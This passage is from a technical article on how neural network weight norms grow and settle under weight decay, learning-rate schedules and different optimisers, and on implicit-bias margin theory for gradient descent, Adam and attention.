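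The test was too short to show whether growth would continue. With PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001, the time scale 1/(ηλ) is 100,000 steps. Merrill and colleagues don't give the number of steps, but Wikitext-2 has about two million words and they used 16 sequences per batch, so one pass probably took a few thousand steps. Over 3,000 steps, weight decay removes only about 3% of a weight. The weights also start far below equilibrium. They start at about 0.02 under PyTorch's defaults, while the equilibrium calculated from the formula is 0.22.

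The threshold they report, between λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, is harder to explain. It fits poorly with their own conclusion about 0.01. For weights of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.001, the noise formula also predicts growth unless λ is above roughly 1. This mismatch may arise because their written formula for weight decay leaves out the learning rate. Decay applied that way would be 1,000 times stronger, which would put the threshold near 0.001. But PyTorch's AdamW does multiply by the learning rate, so they may not have run the formula as written.

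Ding's main run had the same peak learning rate and weight decay as PyTorch's defaults, and it lasted 20,000 steps, a fifth of the time scale. Growth and decay were nevertheless nearly in balance by the end, because Ding lowered the learning rate steadily after step 1,430 and the equilibrium fell with it. The equilibrium was 0.22 at the peak rate, but the formula gives 0.087 at a learning rate of about 0.00015, close to the weights' final value of about 0.09.

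### A full pretraining run

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports weight norms throughout the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. The model was trained on 400 billion tokens in about 81,000 steps, using AdamW with λ = 0.1. The learning rate rose to 0.00045, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

The query and key matrices stopped growing between 120 and 180 billion tokens. The value matrices kept growing until the end of training, at a slowing rate, and grew most in the later layers. The output embedding, which turns the final vectors into logits, peaked near 100 billion tokens and then shrank. The input embedding levelled off at about 250 billion tokens.

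Donaghy and colleagues attribute the change in the query and key matrices to weight decay overtaking growth, but they don't compare its timing with the formula. At their peak learning rate, 1/(ηλ) is about 22,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens at 4.7 million tokens per step, the batch size for most of the run. This time scale gives only a rough estimate of when growth should flatten. A better comparison applies the noise recursion to the actual cosine schedule. Starting from weights of about 0.02, the norm then peaks at around 120 billion tokens, which agrees well with the output embedding and with the early end of the range for queries and keys.

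The architecture may explain why the value matrices don't fit this pattern. OPEN-1B normalises each query and key before multiplying them, with no learned multiplier afterwards. The matrices that produce the queries and keys are therefore scale-invariant, and making them larger doesn't reduce the loss. Making the value matrices larger can reduce it, because they have no similar normalisation. Donaghy and colleagues don't test this explanation, but measuring the raw gradients would settle it.

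The input embedding levelled off even though it had no weight decay. A falling learning rate η can cause this by itself, since noise adds to the squared norm in proportion to η². With OPEN-1B's schedule, about 95% of the growth from noise comes before 250 billion tokens. So a norm can stop growing without having reached equilibrium. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) points out that scale-invariant weights without weight decay grow for as long as training updates them.

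### Why the norm follows the learning rate

Most training runs raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later. The equilibrium is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers the equilibrium to 32% of its earlier value. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained by Wen and colleagues, the norms of the query, key and value matrices rose quickly while the learning rate was rising and shrank as it fell.

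As the learning rate falls, the weights take longer to reach equilibrium because weight decay shrinks them more slowly. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the timescale for this shrinkage, 1/(ηλ) steps, ten times as long. Kosson and colleagues saw weights fall out of equilibrium late in training because they could no longer shrink fast enough. With OPEN-1B's settings, the noise recursion ends with a norm about a quarter below its peak but still about twice the equilibrium for the final learning rate.

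The delay matters less in very long runs. Apte trained a 932-million-parameter language model with Muon, an optimiser that many teams now use in place of AdamW for weight matrices. Muon adjusts each update to change the matrix about equally in every direction, which fixes the update's length. The time scale at the peak learning rate was about 2,100 steps, and the run lasted more than 370,000. The norm peaked early and then fell steadily.

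Reducing the weight decay in step with the learning rate removes this fall. Multiplying λ by η/η_max, where η_max is the peak learning rate, keeps η/λ, and therefore the equilibrium, constant. In Apte's run with this rule, the norm settled at a roughly constant value, and the model reached the ordinary run's best loss in 30% fewer steps.

### Why gradients grow late in training

Apte adopted a rule that Defazio (2025) had proposed for a different reason in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*. The gradient norm often rises sharply towards the end of long language-model runs. This looks like a problem, since one might expect gradients to shrink as a model approaches a good solution.

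Shrinking weights can make the gradient larger. If a scale-invariant matrix is halved, a change of a given size becomes twice as large relative to the matrix, so the loss responds twice as strongly and the gradient doubles. The gradient is thus inversely proportional to the norm. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth would reduce the norm to about a third and make the gradient about three times as large, if the weights had time to adjust and nothing else changed.

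Defazio's derivation for plain SGD predicts that the gradient's norm divided by the weights' norm will settle at √(2λ/η). Under SGD the steps get smaller as the weights grow, so the equilibrium norm grows only as the fourth root of η/λ. In an image network trained at a constant learning rate, the layers started with different ratios and quickly converged on the predicted one. With a cosine schedule, the ratios tracked the prediction until near the end, when the predicted ratio rose sharply as the learning rate approached zero and the actual ratios rose more slowly.

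The language-model test trained a model with 120 million parameters on 200 billion tokens. With AdamW, the weight norm fell rapidly and the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. With Defazio's rule, the weight norm was far more stable, most of the rise in the gradient norm disappeared and the loss was lower. A run of 10 billion tokens was too short to show the effect. The derivation requires a normalisation directly after each layer the rule is applied to. Few layers in this model have one, but Defazio applied the rule to every matrix except the output layer. Chou's weaker assumption may explain why it still worked.

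The gradient norm doesn't always rise much. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) describes later experiments with a linearly decaying learning rate, in which the gradient norm under AdamW changed by only about 25% after warm-up. Under the corrected rule, it was nearly constant.

Gradients can also rise for unrelated reasons. In an earlier attempt at training OPEN-1B, gradients began rising slowly at about 116 billion tokens, close to where the noise formula predicts the norm will peak. Donaghy and colleagues traced the rise to low-precision attention code that returned zero gradients for the queries, while a learned multiplier in the attention layer grew to compensate. The rise stopped after they corrected the code and removed the multiplier.

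## How the norm sets the speed of learning

As the weights grow, a step of a given length turns them through a smaller angle. If the step is at right angles to the weights, the angle in radians is approximately

η‖U‖ / ‖W‖

where η is the learning rate, U is the optimiser's update and W is the weight matrix. Adam and Muon largely fix the length of U, so what changes during training is mainly η/‖W‖, the effective learning rate. Suppose the learning rate stays at 0.001 while a matrix's norm grows from 50 to 200:

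0.001 / 50 = 0.00002

0.001 / 200 = 0.000005

The direction of the weights now changes a quarter as fast, as if someone had cut the learning rate to 0.00025. This hidden decay comes on top of any that engineers schedule. (Under plain SGD the ratio is η/‖W‖², because the gradient of a scale-invariant loss also shrinks as the norm grows.)

Real updates are not exactly at right angles to the weights. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, derived the exact angle Δφ for an update with weight decay λ:

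tan Δφ = η‖U‖√(1 − c²) / ((1 − ηλ)‖W‖ − ηc‖U‖)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between W and U. In their runs with Muon, c changed sharply at the start and then had little direct effect, as expected from the formula. If a step is a hundredth as long as the weights, an outward alignment of 0.15 makes the step rotate the weights by only about 1% less. Alignment therefore affects the speed of learning mostly through the norm growth it causes.

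### Why a higher learning rate doesn't make up for growth

Raising the learning rate η doesn't remedy this slowdown for long, because it also makes the norm grow faster. Once the norm has far outgrown its starting value, it is about η‖U‖√t after t steps at right angles to the parameters. Dividing η by this norm gives 1/(‖U‖√t), which doesn't depend on η.

In *MuonGS*, Glentis, Li and Hong (2026) tested this on a 160-million-parameter language model. They added up the effective learning rate over 20,000 steps, because this sum limits how far the weights can move relative to their size. Without weight decay, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate raised the sum only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with weight decay reached sums of 0.3 to 0.4, and their loss was about 0.02 lower than in the best run without it. A large sum doesn't guarantee a low loss, because the weights may move in unhelpful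 directions.

### Same ratio, same loss

If the effective learning rate sets the speed of learning, runs with different learning rates and norms should learn equally fast when η/‖W‖ is the same. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. Their reference runs used a learning rate that stayed constant for most of training and then fell. In the other runs, the learning rate rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated. After every step of these runs, they rescaled each weight matrix so that η/‖W‖ matched the reference run. All runs in a comparison used the same initial weights and the same training text in the same order.

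The loss curves nearly coincided throughout training. In 26 comparisons, the median average gap was 0.0025, and every gap was below 0.005. The comparisons covered models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, three collections of web text and three optimisers (AdamW, Muon and Signum).

For comparison, the team also repeated one 124-million-parameter configuration with different random seeds. Changing the starting weights produced an average gap of 0.011, and changing the order of the text produced 0.016. The first figure is the fairer one to use, because runs that read different text at a given step will differ somewhat in measured loss even if the models are equally good. At 0.011, it is still more than twice the largest gap between matched runs.

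### Why scale invariance can't explain the match

Because a transformer has residual connections and an unnormalised output layer, its loss depends on the norms of its matrices as well as their directions. A close match would be unsurprising if the loss depended only on direction.

Liu and colleagues changed the 124-million-parameter model to find out what makes the match so close. Most of their models use QK-norm, the same kind of query and key normalisation as in OPEN-1B. Gains are the learned multipliers that follow a normalisation.

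| Setup | Average gap in loss |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.0023 |
| Without QK-norm | 0.0052 |
| Without QK-norm, gains fixed | 0.0184 |
| Standard model, learning rate and norm oscillating together, 2 cycles | 0.0028 |
| The same, 32 cycles | 0.0075 |

The effect of QK-norm is easy to understand, since it stops the scale of the query and key matrices from affecting the attention scores. Fixing the gains makes the model more nearly scale-invariant, but the gap became 3.5 times as large, which is the opposite of what scale invariance predicts.

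Liu and colleagues suspect that training compensates for changes in the norm, with some delay, but they don't explain how. The gains could compensate because, as Wen and colleagues point out, multiplying a matrix by c and dividing the gain in front of it by c leaves the function unchanged. Gains might therefore cancel a slow change in norm but lag behind a fast one, which would fit both the fixed-gain result and the oscillation result. Tracking the gains during matched runs would test this.

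### Weight decay works through the ratio

Liu and colleagues then let the norms evolve freely and adjusted only the learning rate. They trained one model with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, recorded its effective learning rate, and adjusted the learning rate of a model without weight decay to match it. The average gap in loss was 0.0048, whereas the two loss curves differed substantially with the original learning rate. Matching a model with weight decay to one without it also worked.

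The model without weight decay needed a learning rate that climbed to about 0.04, compared with a peak of 0.0018 in the main experiments. Each increase made the norm grow faster, which required a further increase. A continually rising learning rate can compensate for norm growth, at least for the length of this run, but a higher constant rate can't.

Wen and colleagues' two AdamW runs had almost the same training loss, even though their query and key norms differed by a factor of two. At equilibrium the effective learning rate is proportional to √(ηλ), and the product ηλ was the same in both runs, so their effective learning rates at equilibrium were the same too.

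### Fixing the norm outright

Since weight decay controls the effective learning rate only indirectly, Wen and colleagues proposed Hyperball, which holds the norm constant. It can be added to any optimiser, and treats each weight matrix as follows:

1. Record the norm R of the matrix before training.
2. At each step, rescale the optimiser's update to length R.
3. Multiply it by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights.
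4. Rescale the resulting matrix to norm R.

Writing N(X) for a matrix X divided by its norm, one step is

W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(U))

The learning rate is now the length of the step relative to the weights. At η = 0.01, a step at right angles to the weights turns the matrix by about 0.57 degrees, however long training has run. Wen and colleagues apply this to the attention and feedforward matrices and leave the embeddings and gains to Adam, because the size of those parameters can carry information. *Puro-2B* (2026), a recipe for pretraining a small language model for about $5,000, uses Hyperball with Muon and schedules the effective learning rate directly.

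In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than an AdamW model. The two runs differed in both optimiser and norm control, and the team chose their settings by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Hyperball.

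The gain also depends on how well the alternative is tuned. On a public benchmark that counts the steps needed to reach a validation loss of about 3.28, Hyperball cut AdamW's steps from 5,625 to 4,875. Muon needed 3,325 steps with either Hyperball or well-tuned weight decay. Hyperball may help more dependably by making the learning rate easier to choose. Across networks of 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay.

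Experiments that match loss curves suggest that Hyperball, too, works mainly through the effective learning rate. Xiao and colleagues largely reproduced Hyperball's loss curve by changing only the learning rate of Muon with weight decay. They also did the reverse, changing only Hyperball's learning rate to match Muon with weight decay. Liu and colleagues matched the same two methods with an average loss gap of 0.0012, after a short initial period in which the curves differed.

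### Starting behind and finishing ahead

Runs with weight decay or Hyperball often have a higher loss than comparison runs for much of training, then overtake them near the end. Liu and colleagues call this delayed acceleration. Wen and colleagues explain it by comparing the loss to a valley with a river along the bottom. Lasting progress is movement down the river, while random variation between batches pushes the weights up the steep sides. A higher effective learning rate speeds up both movements. The sideways movement raises the loss and hides the progress until the learning rate falls and the weights settle towards the river.

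If this is right, a run needs enough time at a low learning rate to benefit from weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model with and without weight decay, reducing the learning rate over either the last 10% or the last 30% of training. The model with weight decay finished behind the one without it when the reduction took 10% of training, but ahead when it took 30%.

Another experiment tested whether a small norm is useful in itself. Early in the run, the norm roughly matched that of a model with a weight decay of 0.3. It was then allowed to grow faster, and the run ended with a lower loss than that model. A smaller norm helps early in training because it keeps the effective learning rate high, and the larger norm helped later because it reduced that rate.

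The same ratio improves predictions of the loss. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to four runs and applied it to four others with different schedules. Its typical error was 0.024 when it used the learning rate and 0.013 when it used the effective learning rate. For two Hyperball runs, the errors were 0.25 with the learning rate and 0.02 with the effective learning rate. The Hyperball comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Hyperball's learning rate measures relative step size and is not in the same units as an ordinary learning rate.

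### Which schedule is best?

These results leave engineers with a choice of schedule for the effective learning rate. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, derived one for training with a fixed norm. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the current weights and the best direction. A step improves m in proportion to the learning rate, but rescaling the weights to their fixed norm removes some of the alignment already gained:

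dm/dt = aη − bη²m

where a measures how strongly updates point towards the best direction, and b depends on their squared length. The improvement is largest when η = a/(2bm). With steady a and b, m then grows roughly as √t and the best learning rate falls as 1/√t.

This is also the decay that right-angled steps produce when the learning rate is constant and nothing controls the norm. Norm growth can therefore provide a reasonable schedule, at least in this simplified model. Scheduling a decay as well causes trouble because both decays lower the effective learning rate. In Yu and colleagues' runs with weight decay and a cosine schedule, the growing norm lowered this rate quickly early in training and slowed later progress.

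A pure 1/√t schedule leaves the learning rate too high at the end of a practical run, so Yu and colleagues shifted and stretched the curve to end near zero. They tested it on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger model had 35.7 billion parameters, 790 million of them active, and trained on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the new schedule lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with a cosine schedule. Most of the benefit seems to come from the last part of the schedule, since swapping only that part with the last part of a slightly worse schedule transferred about 90% of the difference in loss.

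A fixed norm may also be stricter than necessary. Glentis and colleagues propose MuonGS, which subtracts the part of each Muon update that lies along the weights. The remaining part, at right angles to the weights, still increases the norm, but no faster than √t at a constant learning rate. In long runs with models of 160 and 400 million parameters, Hyperball would have needed about 7–15% more tokens to match MuonGS. Both methods used the same linear decay of the learning rate, so the effective rate fell further under MuonGS. Its advantage might therefore come from a better schedule, and running Hyperball with MuonGS's effective learning rate would settle this. However, Xiao and colleagues found that a steeper decay could speed up Hyperball early in training but leave it behind later.

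### Equal loss, different models

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the loss on text like the training text. Liu and colleagues note that models with matching loss curves may still have different parameters and perform differently on other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) had already found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, performance on later tasks depended on the training algorithm, the model's size and the number of training steps.

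Yu and colleagues' larger models differ in a similar way. The table gives their training loss, loss on separate evaluation text and average score on 11 benchmarks.

| Norm control and schedule | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, cosine | 1.423 | 1.857 | 53.7 |
| Fixed norm, cosine | 1.431 | 1.843 | 56.2 |
| Fixed norm, new schedule | 1.421 | 1.832 | 57.8 |

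The first and last models have almost the same training loss, but their benchmark averages are four points apart. Some of this gap may be chance, because two of the team's smaller fixed-norm runs had the same training and evaluation losses to three decimals but averages of 29.0 and 30.0. A four-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, but the models also differed in effective learning rate, so the norm itself may not be responsible.

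A small gain in loss may also bring no practical benefit. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, an alternative to the transformer. The two optimisers' losses differed by 0.017, more than Yu and colleagues gained from their schedule, but their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%. Models this small score close to chance on several of the tasks, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

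### Weight decay and later fine-tuning

To test how well models learn new tasks after pretraining, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different weight decays in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks covering reasoning, language understanding and safety. Some models used Meta's Llama-2 design and others used the OLMo-2 design from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows which of the tested weight decays gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the best average performance on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

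| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the team tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0. The longest-trained model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but both higher settings gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning. The best weight decay fell as training got longer, and most current models train on far more than 140 tokens per parameter, so the advantage of high values may shrink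 further.

Han and colleagues changed only the weight decay, so their experiments show that it caused the improvement, but they don't show how. Higher weight decay made it easier for a simple linear classifier to read a text's topic or sentiment from the model's internal vectors. It also reduced the gap between the loss on training text and on new text. The product of the query and key matrices used fewer independent directions, about half as many at a weight decay of 1.0. Any of these changes might help fine-tuning, or might just occur alongside whatever does.

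The effective learning rate offers a simpler explanation. At equilibrium, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the weights about three times smaller, so the same fine-tuning step turns them about three times as far. Han and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning learning rate, and models pretrained with higher weight decay still did better, so faster turning during fine-tuning is probably not the whole explanation. The effective learning rate during pretraining also differed. Fine-tuning Wen and colleagues' two models, with learning rates scaled to their norms, would be a cleaner test, because those models had different norms but nearly the same pretraining loss.

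## Which direction the growing weights take

Noise alone can make weights grow, but once a network gets its training examples right, the loss also pushes them outwards. Theorists have worked out which direction the weights tend to take under this push, mostly for networks much simpler than transformers.

Suppose a model has one weight w and one training example, which it classifies correctly whenever w is positive. Let the loss be e^(−w), which falls towards zero without reaching it, as cross-entropy does. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weight grows at the rate

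dw/dt = e^(−w)

Starting from 0, this gives w = log(1 + t), where log is the natural logarithm. The weight reaches 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. A weight that grew as √t would go from 32 to 1,000 over the same period. Growth here is slower because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, whereas T5's √t growth came from steps whose length didn't depend on the size of the gradient.

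### Why a wide margin lowers the loss

A vector of two weights can grow in many directions. Suppose one class has a single example at (1, 2) and the other has one at (−2, −1). A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the results and predicts the first class if the sum is positive. Its boundary is the line through the origin at right angles to the weight vector.

The weights (5, 0) and (3.54, 3.54) both have norm 5, and both classify the two examples correctly. The weights (5, 0) give a vertical boundary, at distance 1 from the first example and 2 from the second. The weights (3.54, 3.54) give a diagonal boundary, at distance 2.12 from both. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, so it is 1 for the vertical boundary and 2.12 for the diagonal one.

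Under the exponential loss, the vertical line has a loss of 0.0068 and the diagonal 0.00005, a ratio of about 137. If both weight vectors had norm 1, the losses would be 0.50 and 0.24, a ratio of about 2. As the norm grows, the loss depends more on the nearest examples, so a wide margin matters more.

The gradient turns the weights towards the diagonal. When the weights are (5, 0), the nearer example pushes them about 148 times as hard as the other one, in the direction (1, 2). Without an explicit requirement to do so, gradient descent finds the same widest-margin boundary that a support vector machine (SVM), a classic method from before deep learning, looks for explicitly.

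### From linear models to deep networks

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models. Their theorem requires data that some linear classifier can separate perfectly, a smooth loss with an exponential tail, and a small constant learning rate. From any starting point, the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

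Here ŵ is the SVM solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates and the direction of w approaches that of ŵ.

The weights approach the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why training can keep improving a classifier long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training data. The classifier may even improve while its loss on new data rises, because each remaining mistake adds more to the loss as the norm grows.

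The margin is also linked to generalisation. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, points to standard theorems that bound a linear classifier's error on new data in terms of its margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens the widest-margin solution to the smallest-norm solution in linear regression, since each is singled out from infinitely many that fit the data. But in regression the weights can converge to a finite solution, whereas here the norm grows forever and only the direction converges.

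Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks whose output scales as the L-th power of their weights. For a ReLU network without biases, L is the number of layers. They define the margin as the smallest output in favour of the correct class across the training examples, divided by ‖θ‖^L so that larger weights alone don't widen it. Once the total training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases under gradient flow.

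The final direction of the weights is less certain than in the linear case. Any direction they approach must satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the widest margin, but these are only first-order conditions, so a direction can satisfy them without having the widest margin overall. The norm also grows more slowly in deeper networks, as (log t)^(1/L) for L layers. With three layers, (log t)^(1/3) rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

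In experiments on handwritten digits, an image network trained at a constant learning rate had a margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased the margin to about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10^(−800), far smaller than ordinary training reaches.

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the weights converges. On a homogeneous function shaped like a Mexican hat, the weights can circle forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction does converge under gradient flow for homogeneous networks built from the usual kinds of layer. If the network is also smooth enough, which rules out ordinary ReLU, the gradient ends up along the same line as the weights. This result is why training steps are expected to line up with the weights eventually.

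The proof excludes biases and residual connections, so it doesn't cover a standard transformer. Ji and Telgarsky also trained an image network with both, and its margins settled too. Merrill and colleagues proved that some transformers are approximately homogeneous. These two results make it plausible, but don't prove, that the theory extends to transformers that fit their data perfectly.

### Attention as a support vector machine

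Softmax also has an exponential tail, which is a separate reason for attention weights to grow. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a single attention operation in which only the weights that determine the attention scores are trained. A token's usefulness depends on how strongly the model would favour the right answer if it attended to that token alone. The loss is lowest when all the attention goes to the most useful token.

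With finite scores, softmax never gives one token all the attention. Even a lead of 10 over a single rival leaves that rival 0.005%. The attention weights therefore keep growing, and the favoured direction is that of the smallest vector p for which

p · (k_best − k_other) ≥ 1

for every other token in every training input, where k is a token's key. This is an SVM that separates the best token from the rest of its input, whereas an ordinary SVM separates inputs of different classes. The argument works even for a loss that falls in a straight line, because the exponential comes from the softmax inside attention.

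Tarzanagh and colleagues proved a narrower result for gradient descent. The weights grow without limit if all tokens in an input other than the most useful one are equally useful. Their direction is certain to reach the best separator only if there is also just one training input. With several inputs, gradient descent may instead settle on tokens that are merely more useful than their closest competitors, depending on where it starts.

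Transformers have separate query and key matrices, which changes which weights training favours. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, compared training the two matrices separately with training their product as a single matrix. Training the product favours a small Frobenius norm, while training the two matrices separately favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions).

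The Frobenius and nuclear norms can rank matrices differently. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a Frobenius norm of 1.41 and a nuclear norm of 2, while for singular values 1.5 and 0 both norms are 1.5. The first matrix therefore has the smaller Frobenius norm, but the second, which acts in only one direction, has the smaller nuclear norm. Separate query and key matrices should thus lead to simpler, lower-rank attention patterns. The proof for separate matrices covers the best solution under a gradually loosened limit on the norm. It does not cover gradient descent, although gradient descent behaved the same way in experiments.

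When a nonlinear layer follows the attention, the model may need to combine several tokens. The experiments suggest that the weights then have two parts. One part grows without limit and excludes the unwanted tokens, and the other stays finite and sets the proportions among the rest.

Weights can grow in this way even under squared loss, which finite weights can often minimise. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a task in which the model must find an earlier token that matches the current one and copy the token after it. A language model does something similar when it completes "Granny" with "Susie" because "Granny Susie" appeared earlier. In a simplified version with two attention layers, the paper fixes the first layer and trains only the combined query–key matrix of the second.

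They proved that, for typical data from this task, no finite matrix brings the loss to zero. If gradient descent nevertheless drives the loss towards zero and meets several technical conditions, the matrix approaches the widest-margin direction and its norm grows in proportion to ½ log t. The factor of ½ arises because the loss squares the attention error. If that error is about e^(−m) at margin m, its square is about e^(−2m), and gradient descent on the square makes m grow half as fast as it would on the unsquared error. Some runs ended with a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to 0.95 with the predicted direction. Longer training might have closed the gap, since these directions converge slowly, or the matrix may have settled in a different direction.

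### Different optimisers, different margins

Soudry and colleagues warned that Adam would move the weights in a different direction from gradient descent. For instance, if the only training example is at (3, 1), gradient descent from zero moves the weights along (3, 1). Adam moves them along (1, 1) because it gives both weights steps of about the same size.

Each of these directions has the widest margin under a different norm. If the weight vector must have a Euclidean norm of 1, the direction (3, 1) gives an output of 3.16 and (1, 1) gives 2.83. If instead its maximum norm, the size of its largest single weight, must be 1, (3, 1) gives 3.33 and (1, 1) gives 4.

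Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved corresponding results for deep networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Adam favours a wide margin in the maximum norm, while Muon favours one in a norm based on the most that any weight matrix can stretch a vector. If Muon trains the matrices and Adam the remaining parameters, as is common, the favoured margin is measured in a combination of the two norms that depends on the two optimisers' learning rates.

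The proofs require smooth homogeneous networks and assume that the direction of the weights converges. They also omit the tiny constant that stops Adam from dividing by zero. The most restrictive condition is that the learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is 1/√t for two layers and close to 1/t for very deep networks, but not so fast that the weights stop moving. In a test on 2,048 images of digits, with a learning rate that met this condition, each type of optimiser achieved the widest margin in its own norm. This was also true with ordinary ReLU, which the proofs don't cover.

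Engineers rarely lower the learning rate according to such a rule. A second paper by Gronich and Vardi (2026), *Watch Your Step*, covers slower schedules and finds that Adam's preference can disappear. For a network with three layers, the results are:

| Learning rate | What Adam favours |
|---|---|
| Falls faster than t^(−0.67) | Wide margin in the maximum norm |
| Falls at a rate between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | The same, if the gradient's direction settles and no weight's share of it vanishes |
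| Falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | Wide margin in a norm that depends on the individual run |

The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, which can shrink by at most 0.1% per step with the default setting. At a high learning rate, once a network has fitted its data, its gradients shrink so quickly that old gradients dominate v. The value of v then shrinks at the same rate for every weight, so the ratios between the weights' values of v stay fixed. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a fixed multiplier for each weight. These multipliers depend on the large gradients early in training, which in turn depend on the starting weights.

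The proof uses a linear network with one unit per layer. On a fixed pair of training examples, Gronich and Vardi could make the final direction any point in a region by changing only the starting weights. So no fixed function of the weights can describe what Adam minimises in such a network, at least with a constant learning rate and more than two layers. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every convex function, including the square of any norm.

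The frozen average also sets the speed of training. The loss eventually falls by about 0.05% per step whatever the learning rate, so it halves roughly every 1,400 steps. This requires the outputs of an L-layer network to grow in proportion to the step count t, and the norm in proportion to t^(1/L). With two layers the norm grows as √t, so under Adam the loss can also produce square-root growth if the network has fitted its data. In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks, trained until the loss reached 10^(−20), the loss fell at almost exactly the predicted speed, and the learning rate that decayed fastest gave the widest margin in the maximum norm.

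Weight decay limits how large the weights can grow. According to Gronich and Vardi's summary, Xie and Li (2024) proved that, for smooth losses, the points AdamW converges to satisfy the KKT conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the maximum norm. This is consistent with the limit of 1/λ on a weight whose updates keep pushing it in the same direction, which is far above the size that noise produces. AdamW's implicit bias therefore concerns the largest weights, and few weights in a real language model are likely to be near the cap.

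The choice of optimiser can change what a network learns from the same data. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, one above and one below. A bent boundary separates the classes best. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal position, while Adam learned a bent one. They proved this for unlimited data and a simplified loss, using a version of Adam that keeps no memory of past gradients and so uses only the sign of the current one. In that setting, every unit's weights grow in proportion to training time t under both methods, so the methods differ in the direction of the weights, not in how fast the norm grows.

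Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmarks where a misleading feature, such as the background of a photograph, usually predicts the right answer. Vasudeva and colleagues don't conclude that Adam is always better, because a preference for simple solutions can also help.

### Is text separable?

The margin theorems describe networks that get every training example right and then keep training forever without weight decay. Pretraining a language model is very different. Lyu and Li's theorem applies once the total loss over all examples is below about 0.69. Han and colleagues' longest-trained model ended with a loss of 2.6 per token, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 7%. Pretraining also passes over most of its text only once or a few times, whereas the theorems assume endless repetition. Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed amount of weight decay,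 the best solution generally doesn't have the widest margin.

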